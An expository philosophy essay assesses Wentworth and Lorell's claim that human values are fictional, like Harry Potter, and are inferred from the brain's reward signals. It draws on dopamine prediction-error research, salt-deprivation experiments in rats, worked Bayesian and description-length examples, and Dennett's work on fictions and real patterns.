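# Whether human values are a kind of fiction, and what follows if they are

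## What are values, rewards and fictions?

People talk about their own values as something they can discover and get wrong. "I thought I wanted that career, but I was wrong" is an ordinary remark, but it is hard to say what the speaker was wrong about. One answer is that values are fictional, like a character in a novel, whom readers can learn about and misunderstand even though no such person exists. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, by the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), develops a detailed version of this view, in which the brain's reward signals play the part of the novel's text. Philosophers had already called numbers, morality and the self fictions, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. The fictional view of values depends on the words "values", "reward" and "fiction", each of which has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

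### What the speaker was wrong about

Suppose someone says of a career in law, "I never really wanted it, I only thought I did". Some versions of this remark need no theory. The speaker may have thought lawyers spend their days in court and then found that they mostly read contracts, which is a mistake about law. Or the speaker may have wanted the job at twenty-two and stopped wanting it by thirty, in which case the earlier belief was true at the time. The interesting case is a speaker who knew what the work was like and did not change much, because then the mistake is about the speaker rather than the job.

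The fact that the speaker was wrong about can't be what they said they wanted, because they did tell friends and admissions officers that they wanted to practise law, and they aren't mistaken about that. Their choices don't show an error either. They applied, paid the fees and stayed for six years. Economists call the ranking that a person's choices imply a "revealed preference", and by that measure the speaker wanted law until the day they resigned. Momentary pleasure is not a much better candidate. A lawyer can enjoy lunch with a client and be miserable through an exam, and neither feeling settles whether they value the career. People put up with years of unpleasantness for things that they go on valuing.

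Stated preferences, revealed preferences and passing pleasures are all evidence, sometimes good evidence, of what someone values, but the speaker in the example had all three and still got it wrong. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use "values" for something else. In the discussion under their essay, a reader asked what the word meant and was told that values are whatever a person's "beliefs about values" are beliefs about, and that this definition is "backwards/twisty".

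This definition is odd but respectable. Nineteenth-century astronomers used the name "Vulcan" for the planet they held responsible for irregularities in Mercury's orbit. The name let them discuss the planet before they knew whether it existed, and it turned out not to. Similarly, we can first define a person's values as whatever their beliefs about their values refer to, and then ask whether any such thing exists. Those beliefs are the person's current estimate, which they can revise, though there may be nothing they are estimating.

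"Values" here means what a person values, which may not be morally good. Someone can value revenge, know that they value it, and think it wrong. The online essay *Don't use the phrase "human values"* complains that the phrase blurs the line between what people prefer and what is good, and that writers who use it often assume without argument that satisfying preferences is good. One commenter defended the vagueness, saying that "values" is a deliberate placeholder for something that is not quite preference, utility, morality or goodness, and that nobody can yet describe well. That is a fair defence of using a vague word, but it doesn't justify inferring "it is worth valuing" from "she values it". Likewise, a theory on which a person's values are fictional has no consequences for right and wrong without a further argument.

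### Reward, in programs and in brains

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. A program in some state takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is high when things have gone well and low when they have gone badly. Nobody shows it the right action, so it must find the behaviour that brings the most reward over the long run. Since an action that brings little reward now may lead to more later, many such programs store an estimate, for each state, of the total reward still to come, with distant rewards counting for less. Computer scientists call this estimate the "value" of the state. The word can confuse in a discussion of human values, because even a chess position or a half-empty battery has value in this sense. Whether this kind of value has much to do with what a person cares about is an open question.

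The program improves its forecasts by checking each one against what happens next. Write *V(s)* for the forecast at the current state, *r* for the reward that arrives, *V(s′)* for the forecast at the following state, and *γ* for the discount on later rewards, a number between 0 and 1. The prediction error is then

*δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)*

and the program shifts *V(s)* by some fraction of *δ*. As Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount, Sutton and Barto introduced this method, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. It extended a rule that psychologists had devised for animals, on which an outcome teaches an animal something only so far as the outcome surprises it.

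Suppose, for example, that a light comes on and a sip of juice worth 1 follows, that there is no discount, and that the program corrects half of each error. On the first trial the forecast attached to the light is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 and the forecast rises to 0.5. The error at the juice is 0.5 on the second trial, 0.25 on the third, and so on towards zero. As it shrinks, an error grows at the light, because the light comes at unpredictable moments and now raises the forecast of reward. Once the forecast is close to 1, if the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is about −1.

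Something very like this happens in monkeys. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague published an analysis of recordings from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Dudhabhate and Costa report that between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when a reward is delayed, firing dips at the time it was due and a burst follows when it arrives.

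Recordings alone can't show whether the signal causes learning. Better evidence comes from an effect called blocking. If a rat has already learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light because it already expects the food. In an experiment that Dudhabhate and Costa describe, Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons and found that this substitute for surprise was enough to restore the missing learning.

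The match is impressive but incomplete. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many of them do not carry anything that looks like a prediction error. In one region, dopamine release ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simple rule does not predict. The experiments in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* suggest that dopamine also matters for learning about events that are not rewarding at all. It is therefore wrong to call dopamine the brain's reward, because some dopamine activity concerns other things and the rest tracks the difference between actual and expected reward.

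This second point is easy to forget when discussing values. Someone who comes home every evening to a family they love, and expects to, may get very little prediction error from it, but they clearly still value their family. Wentworth and Lorell use "reward signals" loosely to mean the brain's signals that something is going well or badly, and do not tie them to one kind of cell. This is probably wise, although it makes the claim harder to test.

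Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that it is incomplete to equate a person's values with either the rewards or the forecasts of reward that their brain represents, because reward also plays another role in thought in humans and other animals.

### Fictionalism and error theory

Fictionalism about a subject is the view that claims about it do not, or should not, aim at literal truth, and instead serve as a kind of useful fiction. Philosophers have defended it for numbers, possible worlds, scientific theories, morality and even ordinary objects such as tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) distinguishes two claims that are often combined under the name. For numbers, the claim about language is that people who talk about them are not trying to say what is literally true, and the claim about existence is that there are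 no numbers.

Either claim can hold without the other. An atheist who wants everyone to stop talking about God accepts the claim about existence but rejects religious talk even as a fiction. A philosopher with no opinion on whether numbers exist might still think that shoppers who say "the number of apples is two" mean only to say something about apples. The encyclopedia's entry reasonably treats the claim about language as the distinctively fictionalist one, because many people deny that something exists without being fictionalists about it.

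The claim about language comes in two forms. Hermeneutic fictionalists say that people already treat what they say about values as make-believe, whether or not they have noticed, while revolutionary fictionalists say that people should start doing so. A hermeneutic fictionalist needs evidence that the former lawyer did not mean "I was wrong" literally, even though the lawyer may well say otherwise. A revolutionary fictionalist can accept that the lawyer meant it literally, but has to show that talking about values would still be worthwhile once everyone treated it as make-believe. Richard Joyce has proposed a revolutionary fictionalism about morality.

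Many of these proposals are based on an error theory. Moral error theorists hold that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that there are no facts of the required kind, so the claims all fail. J. L. Mackie gave the best-known statement of this view in 1977. Error theorists disagree about whether to abolish moral talk or keep it, and revolutionary fictionalism is one way of keeping it. Hermeneutic fictionalism does not attribute this error to speakers, because it holds that they were never trying to state moral facts.

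Under an error theory about personal values, everything anyone has ever believed about what they value would be false. The former lawyer would be right that "I value practising law" is false, but "I value teaching" would be false for the same reason. The lawyer, who left to become a teacher after learning something about themselves, would only have replaced one false belief with another. If people really do learn about their values, a theory of values has to distinguish better estimates from worse ones.

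Fiction does allow for that difference if we add a short phrase. "Sherlock Holmes is a detective" is false as a claim about the world, since Holmes doesn't exist. "According to the stories, Sherlock Holmes is a detective" is true, because it is a claim about the books, which do exist. "According to the stories, Sherlock Holmes is a baker" is false, so a reader who believes it has made a real mistake, which rereading will correct.

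Fictionalists use the same device elsewhere, though they disagree about how to apply it. Suppose a shopper says "the number of apples is two". On one reading, the shopper means that, according to the fiction of numbers, the number of apples is two. On another, the shopper asserts whatever fact about the apples makes the sentence true in the fiction, namely that there is an apple, and another apple, and no more. The second reading seems better for most purposes, since the shopper is surely talking about apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records Joyce's objection that the first reading confuses telling a story with describing one. Applied to values, the second reading would make "I value music" a claim about something real in the speaker, and talk of the value would be a convenient way to make that claim.

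Adding "according to the story" does not work for every claim about fiction. "SpongeBob is a better role model than Superman" may well be correct, but it is not part of either character's story. People make similar comparisons between values, for instance that someone's values at forty are better than the ones they had at twenty. A fictionalist needs a separate account of these comparisons.

### Three senses of "fiction"

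In everyday speech, a fiction is often just a falsehood. A detective who calls an alibi a fiction means that the suspect was not where they claimed to be, and the right response is to stop believing the alibi. If values were fictions in this sense, the error theorist would be right about them.

Fictional characters are different, because some questions about them have no answer. A careful reader of *Moby-Dick* still knows more about its narrator, Ishmael, than a careless one does. Daniel Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, points out that readers can even go beyond what the author wrote. Conan Doyle never tells us how many nostrils Sherlock Holmes had, but we can safely say two. There is no answer to whether Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, because neither the text nor any reasonable extrapolation from it supplies one. The same question about Aristotle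 has an answer, even if nobody will ever find it. An author can also add to a character by writing another book, which may settle a question that had no answer before, or contradict the earlier book.

Dennett's other example is the centre of gravity, which he calls a "theorist's fiction". It is a posit, which a theory introduces to make the behaviour of other things easier to describe and predict. A centre of gravity has a location but no other physical properties, such as mass or colour. Even if a machine's centre of gravity turned out to follow exactly the same path as a particular iron atom in the crankshaft, it would be a mistake to say that it was that atom. A centre of gravity can also jump. If someone sticks a lump of chewing gum on the handle of a pitcher, the pitcher's centre of gravity moves to a new point without passing through the points between.

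Yet statements about centres of gravity can be true, and people can't just make them up. The pitcher's centre of gravity depends on how its mass is distributed, and someone who misjudges it may let the pitcher fall. In *Artifactual selves* (2016) Dennett repeats that such a fiction, like the Equator, is an abstraction and not an illusion.

Posits and fictional characters have no hidden nature beyond what the theory or the text gives them, which is why Dennett can move from one to the other in a single paper. Someone who wonders whether centres of gravity might really be neutrinos misunderstands what a centre of gravity is, just as someone who wonders whether Holmes had a mole misunderstands what a fictional character is. Atoms are different, because although scientists inferred them from their effects long before anyone could make an image of one, they have properties that no theory gave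 them and that physicists could go on to discover. So values aren't necessarily fictional just because we infer them and never observe them directly.

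## How can a person learn about values that are fictional?

Wentworth and Lorell answer this question in two 2024 essays. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* discusses where a person could get evidence about their own values. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* discusses what that evidence could be about. Their argument has seven steps.

1. People hold beliefs about what they value, and they revise those beliefs when they get new evidence.
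2. It is hard to see what this evidence could be, because facts about the world outside a person don't settle what that person should want.
3. The role of reward signals is also unclear. They influence what people come to value, but they are not themselves values.
4. One assumption solves both puzzles: the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about the person's values.
5. The values are whatever the reward signals depict, in the way that the Harry Potter books depict Harry. More exactly, they are the consistent valuation that gives a compact description of the signals.
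6. Nothing else in the world corresponds to these values, so they are fictional in the sense that Harry is.
7. They still exist to the extent that the compact description works, and whether it works is a question of fact.

The first four steps come from the first essay and the rest from the second. Someone could accept the first four and reject the others, because a brain might treat reward as evidence about values even if there were no such values.

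### Learning and learning about

Step 1 relies on a distinction between "learning" and "learning about". A rat that gets a shock in one arm of a maze and stops going there has learned something, in the sense that its behaviour has adapted. Behaviour can adapt in this way without a representation that is supposed to match something else. Learning about something involves correcting such a representation, as when a cartographer finds that her map puts a river in the wrong place and redraws it.

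Wentworth and Lorell claim that people learn about their values the way a cartographer learns about terrain, and their main evidence is how people talk. People say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they spent years following what they now regard as a social script. These remarks report a belief and its correction, whereas "I used to feel that urge and now I don't" reports only a change of feeling. Because people talk about beliefs and corrections so naturally, Wentworth and Lorell consider this talk strong evidence that something in our heads works like a belief about values.

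"Strong" seems too generous. As one reader pointed out, people also say "I used to care deeply about that, but I don't care as much now", without admitting to any mistake. Ordinary speech supports the modest claim that people sometimes think they were wrong about what they value, but it can't show that they were.

The puzzle in step 2 is a version of the is-ought gap, the principle that statements about how things are do not by themselves entail anything about how they ought to be. Wentworth and Lorell's version is that an agent could pursue any goal in the same world. A climber could not work out from a complete survey of a mountain whether to care about reaching the top. But if the climber can learn about their values, some fact must count as evidence.

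The proposal is that this fact is inside the climber. Elation at the summit is an event in the brain, and the brain uses it as evidence about the climber's values, just as it uses what the climber sees as evidence about the weather. Beliefs about values then belong to the same system as the climber's other beliefs, so ordinary information can bear on them too.

This proposal bridges less of the gap than the essay's title suggests. The climber infers from elation that they value climbing, which is still a fact about the climber and not about what they ought to do. The proposal also depends on the assumption that reward is a sign of value. Nobody could learn that from reward alone, so the brain presumably starts out with it.

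### A plate of ant larvae

The main example in the first essay is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A diner eats some, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then somebody explains what they are. The diner pictures squirming larvae and feels disgust, a negative reward signal, so they lower their estimate of the dish's value. Somebody else mentions that escamoles are very healthy. This news triggers no reward signal, but the diner already believes that they value health, so they raise the estimate again. Finally, the diner decides that the disgust may well have come from an automatic aversion to putting insects in one's mouth, and reverses part of the reduction it caused.

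The last stage is a case of explaining away, in which the probability of one cause of an event falls when we discover another sufficient cause. In Lorell's example, either rain or a sprinkler could have made the pavement wet, so when we learn that the sprinkler ran last night, we become less confident that it rained.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the diner. Let the probability that the diner truly dislikes escamoles, in the sense that they disvalue eating them, be 0.3 at the start, and let the probability that they have a built-in aversion to insects be 0.5. Suppose that these are independent, that either is enough to cause disgust, and that nothing else causes it. The diner escapes disgust only if both causes are absent, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the probability of disgust is 0.65. Since true dislike always causes disgust,

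*P*(dislike | disgust) = 0.3 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46.

The disgust has therefore raised the probability of true dislike from 0.30 to 0.46. Now suppose the diner remembers recoiling from fried crickets and other insects, and becomes certain that they have the aversion. With the aversion present they were bound to feel disgust whether or not they truly dislike escamoles, so the disgust is no longer evidence either way:

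*P*(dislike | disgust, aversion) = 0.30.

In this version, reflection cancels the whole effect of the disgust, while in Wentworth and Lorell's it cancels only part. We get their result if the aversion usually but not always causes disgust, say four times out of five. The disgust then raises the probability of true dislike to 0.52, and learning about the aversion lowers it to 0.35, still a little above where it started. The diner may still feel disgusted throughout, but give the feeling less weight.

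Wentworth and Lorell regard explaining away as a nontrivial prediction of their view. If people learn about values the way they learn about everything else, the familiar patterns of ordinary reasoning should appear there too. This is right, but something similar happens in much simpler learners, such as rats, which show the blocking effect. The simple rule for correcting forecasts accounts for that effect without assuming that the rats have beliefs about values. A better test would be whether people revise their estimates after the event, with no new reward, as the diner does on reflection.

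The calculation also assumes that the aversion to insects is not one of the diner's values, but we could equally say that the diner values not eating insects. A reader raised this problem using the example of a sadist who gets a reward from hurting people but does not want to hurt them. One of the authors replied that a sadist who knows they have a hardwired response should think it less likely that they actually value hurting people. The reply uses the distinction between values and other causes of reward without justifying it. To justify it, Wentworth and Lorell have to say what values are.

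### The object on the screen

The second essay begins with a television showing a video of a bizarre object called a "squirgle". A one-off piece of code generated the video, so there is no physical squirgle. Viewers can still recognise the same squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot on it will be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. They can also mistake the scratch for a hair, and may discover their error in the next close-up.

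Wentworth and Lorell agree that the lights on the screen and the pattern in J. K. Rowling's brain are physical, but they count them as symbols for things that are not out in the world. On their view, the viewers and the readers of Harry Potter are learning about what the symbols stand for, not about the lights or the pattern.

In their view, the squirgle is "a thing" exactly to the extent that the images can be compressed, meaning described compactly as images of one object. Describing the object once and then giving its position and lighting in each frame is much shorter than describing every frame separately. If the screen showed random static, positing an object would not shorten the description, so there would be no squirgle. The concept of Harry Potter likewise shortens the description of many pages and films, because the same boy appears throughout them, and a reader who refused to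 use it would find the next chapter much harder to predict.

For values, the images are the reward signals that a person's brain receives over a lifetime. If we can describe most of these signals compactly as the product of a consistent valuation, then the person has those values. The valuation might put a high value on friendship, a lower one on music and a negative one on humiliation. In a later discussion, Wentworth gave the example of sports cars. If positive signals keep occurring around sports cars, and the person's other values don't already account for them, the brain can shorten its description by assigning a high value to sports cars. If the person gets the same signals from anything their neighbours admire, a single value for status explains them better. Values in this sense are a latent variable, which a model posits to explain observations but nobody observes directly.

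This suggests a way to decide whether the diner's aversion is part of their values. A reflex that responds only to insects near the mouth, and stays the same whatever else the diner learns, may be simplest to describe separately, like a scratch on the television's glass rather than on the squirgle. But the essays don't develop this idea, and it isn't obvious that everyone would have to draw the line in the same place.

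Wentworth and Lorell say that their claim is empirical. If a person's reward signals did not compress in this way, they write, a sceptic who said that beliefs about values are not about anything would be "entirely correct". Without this concession, steps 5 to 7 would make values exist by definition.

The claim would fail if, for example, human reward came from a collection of separate reflexes for sweetness, warmth, approval, novelty and so on, each with its own triggers and with no consistent ranking among them. The shortest description of the rewards would then be a list of the reflexes, and "I value honesty" would not refer to anything on it. The claim could also hold only in part. Someone's rewards might compress well for family but hardly at all for work, and by this criterion they would have definite values only about family.

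The essays contain no measurements. A direct test of their claim would need a long record of one person's reward signals and an agreed way to measure the length of a description, and Wentworth and Lorell supply neither. Everyday experience gives the claim some support, since we can often predict what will please or upset a friend. This is decent evidence that people's rewards follow some pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern is a consistent valuation.

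### When values change

Suppose the squirgle on the screen gradually turns into a different squirgle. The shortest description of the whole video then has two objects, an earlier one and a later one. If a viewer instead notices a feathery patch that was there all along, the shortest description still has one object, and only the viewer's beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values in the same way.

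They give no formula, but there is a standard way to make such comparisons. We measure a description in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. We then add the bits needed to state the values to the bits needed to state the rewards once we know the values. Rewards that the values make nearly certain take almost no bits, while a surprise with odds of about a thousand to one against takes about ten. Here are purely illustrative figures for twenty years of one person's life.

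| Description | Stating the values | Dating the change | Stating the rewards, given the values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of values | 20 bits | – | 60 bits | 80 bits |
| Two sets of values | 40 bits | 5 bits | 25 bits | 70 bits |

Stating the second set of values takes 25 extra bits but shortens the description of the rewards by 35, so we conclude that this person's values changed. If we convert the description lengths to probabilities, the ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one in favour of a change. We have to count the bits needed to state the second set because two sets of values can always fit the rewards at least as well as one. If we didn't count them, we would interpret every bad mood as a change of values.

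Suppose the lawyer who left to teach had felt flat after winning cases from the first year, and had always cheered up when explaining the law to trainees. One set of values might take 20 bits to state, and the rewards another 30 bits to describe given those values, for a total of 50. A second set would add 25 bits and shorten the description of the rewards by perhaps two. So the lawyer's values stayed the same, and for six years the lawyer had a false belief about them.

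The essay's example is someone who thinks they value power even at some cost to other people. When the chance comes, they feel much more squeamish about stepping on others than they expected. On reflection, they decide that they would have felt this way at any earlier time, and that their values were therefore constant and their estimate of them was wrong.

The analogy with the video is weaker here, because a viewer can go back to the earlier images but a person can't replay their old reward signals. The person who wanted power is judging how they would have felt in situations that never arose, and they may well prefer a story in which they were always decent. Comparing descriptions doesn't help much either. If no earlier occasion tested their feelings about power, a description with one set of values fits the evidence as well as a description with two, and it is shorter. So when there is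 little evidence about a person's past, the criterion favours the conclusion that their values stayed the same.

Ageing and parenthood are the essay's examples of real change in values, because the body sends different reward signals as people grow older or have children. Ageing fits well because the rewards can follow a different steady pattern in each period of life. If someone got strong rewards from parties at twenty and gets them from quiet evenings at sixty, two sets of values should give a shorter description of those rewards than one set would.

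Parenthood is a less clear case. Suppose a man found babies dull until he had a daughter, and now thinks about little else. His values may have changed, or he may always have valued any child of his own far more than other people's children, and had no child before. The second description needs only one set of values and a change in his circumstances. His reactions to other babies could show which description is better. If strangers' babies now delight him too, a constant preference for his own child doesn't explain that, and a change in values becomes the better description.

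### The salt-starved rat

A reader of the second essay raised the same difficulty with rats. A rat with enough sodium finds very salty water disgusting, while a rat short of sodium seeks it out. If values simply followed the reward signals, the rat's values would flip. The reader thought it more insightful to say that the rat always values homeostasis, the steady maintenance of its internal state. The authors replied that their criterion allows this, as long as the constant value gives the shorter description.

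*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes the experiment behind the example, in which Robinson and Berridge raised rats that had never lacked salt. Occasionally a stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to dread the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce the sensation of severe salt deprivation. When the stick next appeared, with no spray, the rats went straight to it and gnawed at it.

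The rats had not learned from experience that salt is good when one lacks it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* discusses a related experiment in which the researchers did not let the rats taste salt in their new state until after the crucial test. The change also works in both directions. In the experiments in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats had drunk salt solution in one compartment and water in another. Sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats the water compartment, and when the experimenters swapped the two groups' states, the preferences swapped too.

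Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, show how one constant value could produce both reactions. Their model has a fixed set point for sodium, *H\**, and the reward for a drink is the amount by which it brings the animal closer to that point. If the current level is *H* and the drink adds *K*, then in the simplest version

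reward = |*H\** − *H*| − |*H\** − (*H* + *K*)|.

Suppose the set point is 10 and a drink adds 2. A depleted rat at level 4 goes from 6 units away to 4, so its reward is +2. A rat at level 10 goes from 0 units away to 2, so its reward is −2. The same drink has opposite rewards, even though the set point is the same.

The researchers tuned this model to one behavioural result: potassium made up only a tenth of what sodium-deprived rats drank when they could choose between potassium and sodium. The simulated rats' dopamine responses to sodium then also rose with deprivation and fell with satiety, as they do in real rats. This is good evidence that a constant set point is enough to explain the main pattern, but not that it explains everything. Zhang and Berridge found in 2009 that even salt-deprived rats like moderately salty water better than extremely salty water, although the stronger solution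 would restore their sodium faster. Presumably the rats also have a constant dislike of very strong tastes.

The set-point description is more complicated than "likes salt" or "dislikes salt", so it gives a shorter total only if it saves bits elsewhere. Suppose, again for illustration, that it takes 30 bits, that each of the simple descriptions takes 10, and that recording when each switch between them happened takes 5. If the rat has switched once, two sets of values need only 25 bits. After ten switches they need 70, and the set-point description is much shorter. So after watching the rat for a week we would say that its values had changed, but after watching it for a year we would say that they hadn't. This is fine if the shorter record only gives us a provisional estimate, but then the values themselves must depend on a longer record, and Wentworth and Lorell don't say how long. Ageing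 differs from salt hunger because it happens only once, so a rule such as "parties before forty-five and quiet evenings after" is just two sets of values written as one.

The rats also show how little we know about where to find the reward signals. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers found that an animal's sodium balance changes how its dopamine neurons respond to salt. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region that many scientists associate with motivation, did not change the animals' appetite for salt. Anyone trying to compress a rat's rewards would have to record more than dopamine in that region.

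### Misleading rewards

If the left half of the television suddenly turns blue, a viewer will conclude that the set is faulty, not that half the squirgle has become a blue rectangle, because televisions often fail like this and the squirgle has never changed that way. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to the rush from a drug. The user knows that the drug produces the rush by acting on the brain's reward system, so the rush is poor evidence that they value anything new. This is another case of explaining away, with the drug taking the role of the aversion to insects.

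They think this is why people can avoid wireheading, which means tampering with the reward signal instead of getting what it normally tracks. A program that aims only to maximise its reward should tamper if it can. But someone who treats reward as evidence about their values, and acts on those values, gains nothing by faking the evidence. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed an idealised version of such a learner, mainly to prevent wireheading. Some drug users, however, say that they do value the drug, and the blue screen doesn't settle whether they are mistaken.

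The blue screen is also an unusually easy fault to notice. Duriez and colleagues discuss a harder one. Rats that are short of sodium and have no relevant experience can't tell lithium chloride from sodium chloride by taste. They like both equally, although lithium does not restore their sodium, so the reward signal is wrong. In the model, the simulated rat corrects its estimate of each drink by tracking how the drink changes its internal sodium level. A person who gets misleading rewards from flattery, for example, has no comparable internal measure to track. They have to rely on other rewards, such as how they feel the next day, and on what they already believe about themselves.

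One reader asked what would happen if you lost all your reward signals but had a device that could program new ones. You would probably try to restore your old excitement at solving problems and your old disgust at eating bugs. The reader concluded that values must depend on more than the reward signals, since you would be using your values to program the new signals.

The reply compared the brain to a messaging app that keeps its users' messages in a database, with copies in a faster but less stable cache. If the engineers lose the database, they can refill it from the cache, but normally the database determines which messages the users have. Beliefs about values are like the cache. This answer is reasonable for a short interruption, but less convincing for someone who programs their own rewards and lives with them for thirty years, because those rewards could no longer correct the beliefs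 that produced them. Even according to the reply, a mind that had never had any values or rewards would have no particular reason to choose one setting of the device over another.

### Learning about the dish or about oneself

The most basic objection is that someone who tries a thing, expecting it to be excellent, and finds it disappointing seems to have learned something about the thing and nothing about their values. The reader who made this objection had never eaten escamoles. He said that trying them would only show him what they are like to eat, and that if he liked them, it would make no sense to ask whether he always had. He also thought that a teenager who outgrows an ideal has changed, as wine matures in a barrel, rather than discovered what they valued all along.

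Wentworth and Lorell reply that the brain models the world as though there were values to learn about, and tries to learn about them in the usual way. They don't infer from this that the values exist. One of them compared the brain to a reasoner programmed to believe it lives in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of black and white cells, and then connected to a webcam. The reasoner would keep trying to locate "gliders", a kind of moving pattern in that world, though there are none in front of the camera. A day after publishing the first essay, Wentworth and Lorell added a note that it would be more accurate to say that people reason as though there were real values.

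This reply is coherent, but it concedes a lot to the objector. The objector denies that the diner needs any belief about values to make sense of the meal, and saying that such a belief might be about nothing doesn't answer that objection. Wentworth and Lorell need cases in which a belief about values explains something that a belief about the dish does not.

Escamoles are not a good case, and neither are most animal experiments. Byrnes contrasts the salt experiment with one by Dickinson and Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food. When later tested while thirsty, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar-water while thirsty preferred the lever. It is simpler to describe these rats as having learned that sugar-water is especially satisfying when one is thirsty than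 as having learned about their values.

The person who wanted power is a better case. When they flinch at pushing a colleague aside, they can also predict that they would hate to evict a tenant or take credit for a friend's work, though they have learned nothing new about tenants or friends. A belief about what they value connects these predictions in a way that separate beliefs about each situation would not. The compression criterion also leads us to expect this, because a value that applies to many different situations may shorten the description of a life a lot, while one that applies to a single dish hardly shortens it.

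The teenager's values, however, may simply have changed. In a later discussion, one of the authors accepted that values do change, but predicted that in most cases only people's estimates of them do. If so, "I thought I valued this, but I didn't really" should be true more often than "I used to value this, but now I don't." He added that asking people would probably not settle the question, because most don't carefully track the difference. For now the prediction is little more than a guess, and most teenagers could be described equally well as changing in their actual values, like the maturing wine.

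## Is "fiction" the right word for such values?

"Fiction" can mean a falsehood, a character in a story, or something a theorist posits. Wentworth and Lorell can't mean a falsehood, because they think that people learn about their values. They say they mean a character, and compare values to Harry Potter. But most of their argument requires only that values be posits, because people can learn about a posit and misjudge it too.

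They are also not fictionalists in the usual philosophical sense. Fictionalists claim that people speak in a spirit of make-believe, or should. Wentworth and Lorell think people have ordinary beliefs about their values, and they don't ask anyone to pretend. On their account, "I value music" can be true without "according to the story" in front of it, if the speaker's reward signals support it. If "fictional" adds anything to this, it must be a claim about what values are.

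### The words and the boy

According to *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, calling Harry fictional means that we can only ever see him through a "screen", such as a page or a film. This definition is too broad by itself because it also covers things that are not fictional, such as the Earth's core, which geologists know only through instruments, and Cleopatra, whom historians know only through texts, coins and the like. The essay therefore relies on its further claim that the symbols on the screen have no physical referent, meaning that they don't stand for anything in the world. The name "Cleopatra" refers to a woman who died in 30 BC, but there is no boy to whom "Harry Potter" refers.

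This is harder to show for values than for Harry. A real Harry would have to be a boy with a body, and a pattern in J. K. Rowling's brain is not a boy. But a valuation doesn't need a body, and a brain could contain one much as a pocket calculator contains a procedure for multiplying. Suppose neuroscientists found circuits that stored how much someone cares about friendship, music and humiliation, and that produced the person's reward signals. We would naturally say they had found the person's values, and it would be odd to keep calling those values fictional.

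We may never find such circuits, because the brain's reward machinery may be so scattered that no part of it looks like a valuation. But that is a question for neuroscience, and Wentworth and Lorell offer no evidence on it. They flag one empirical claim, that reward signals compress well, but the claim that nothing physical corresponds to values seems to be empirical too.

Calling values fictional is also in tension with Wentworth and Lorell's claim that the brain treats reward as *evidence* about values. Readers don't treat the Harry Potter books as evidence that a boy went to a school for wizards. If reward signals are evidence for something that isn't there, values are less like Harry than like Vulcan, the planet that astronomers wrongly inferred from Mercury's orbit. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this result only because they hold that values exist to the extent that the signals compress,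 which raises the question of whether compression makes values real.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used compression to answer a similar question about beliefs. He wanted a milder realism, whereas many philosophers assumed that beliefs must either exist in the full sense, like viruses, or not exist at all, like banshees. He began with a simpler case, a set of pictures made of 900 dots.

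Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. The program that printed them alternated ten black dots with ten white, producing five black bars, but it added random errors at rates that varied between pictures. To send someone an exact copy, one could list every dot, which takes 900 bits, or send the rule for the bars followed by a list of the exceptions. Dennett doesn't calculate the lengths, but they are easy to estimate. Suppose the rule takes 20 bits and we code the exceptions efficiently.

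| Share of dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 73 | about 93 |
| 25 per cent | about 730 | about 750 |
| 50 per cent | 900 | 920 |

When half the dots are wrong, listing every dot is shorter than describing the bars and correcting the errors. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it. The bars are therefore real in the second row of the table, where the picture looks very messy, but not in the third, even though the same program printed both.

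The phrase "whether or not anybody can come up with it" matters for values. If we translated one of the noisier pictures into a string of digits and letters, hardly anyone would notice the pattern, but it would still be there. Likewise, a person's rewards could follow a consistent valuation that neither the person nor their friends had noticed. A theory on which people can be wrong about themselves should allow for this.

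Wentworth and Lorell's test for whether values are "a thing" is very close to Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real. So if reward signals compress in the right way, values pass a test Dennett designed to show that something is real. Dennett looks for patterns in what people do, while Wentworth and Lorell look for them in what the brain receives as reward, but this difference doesn't explain why one set of patterns should be real and the other fictional.

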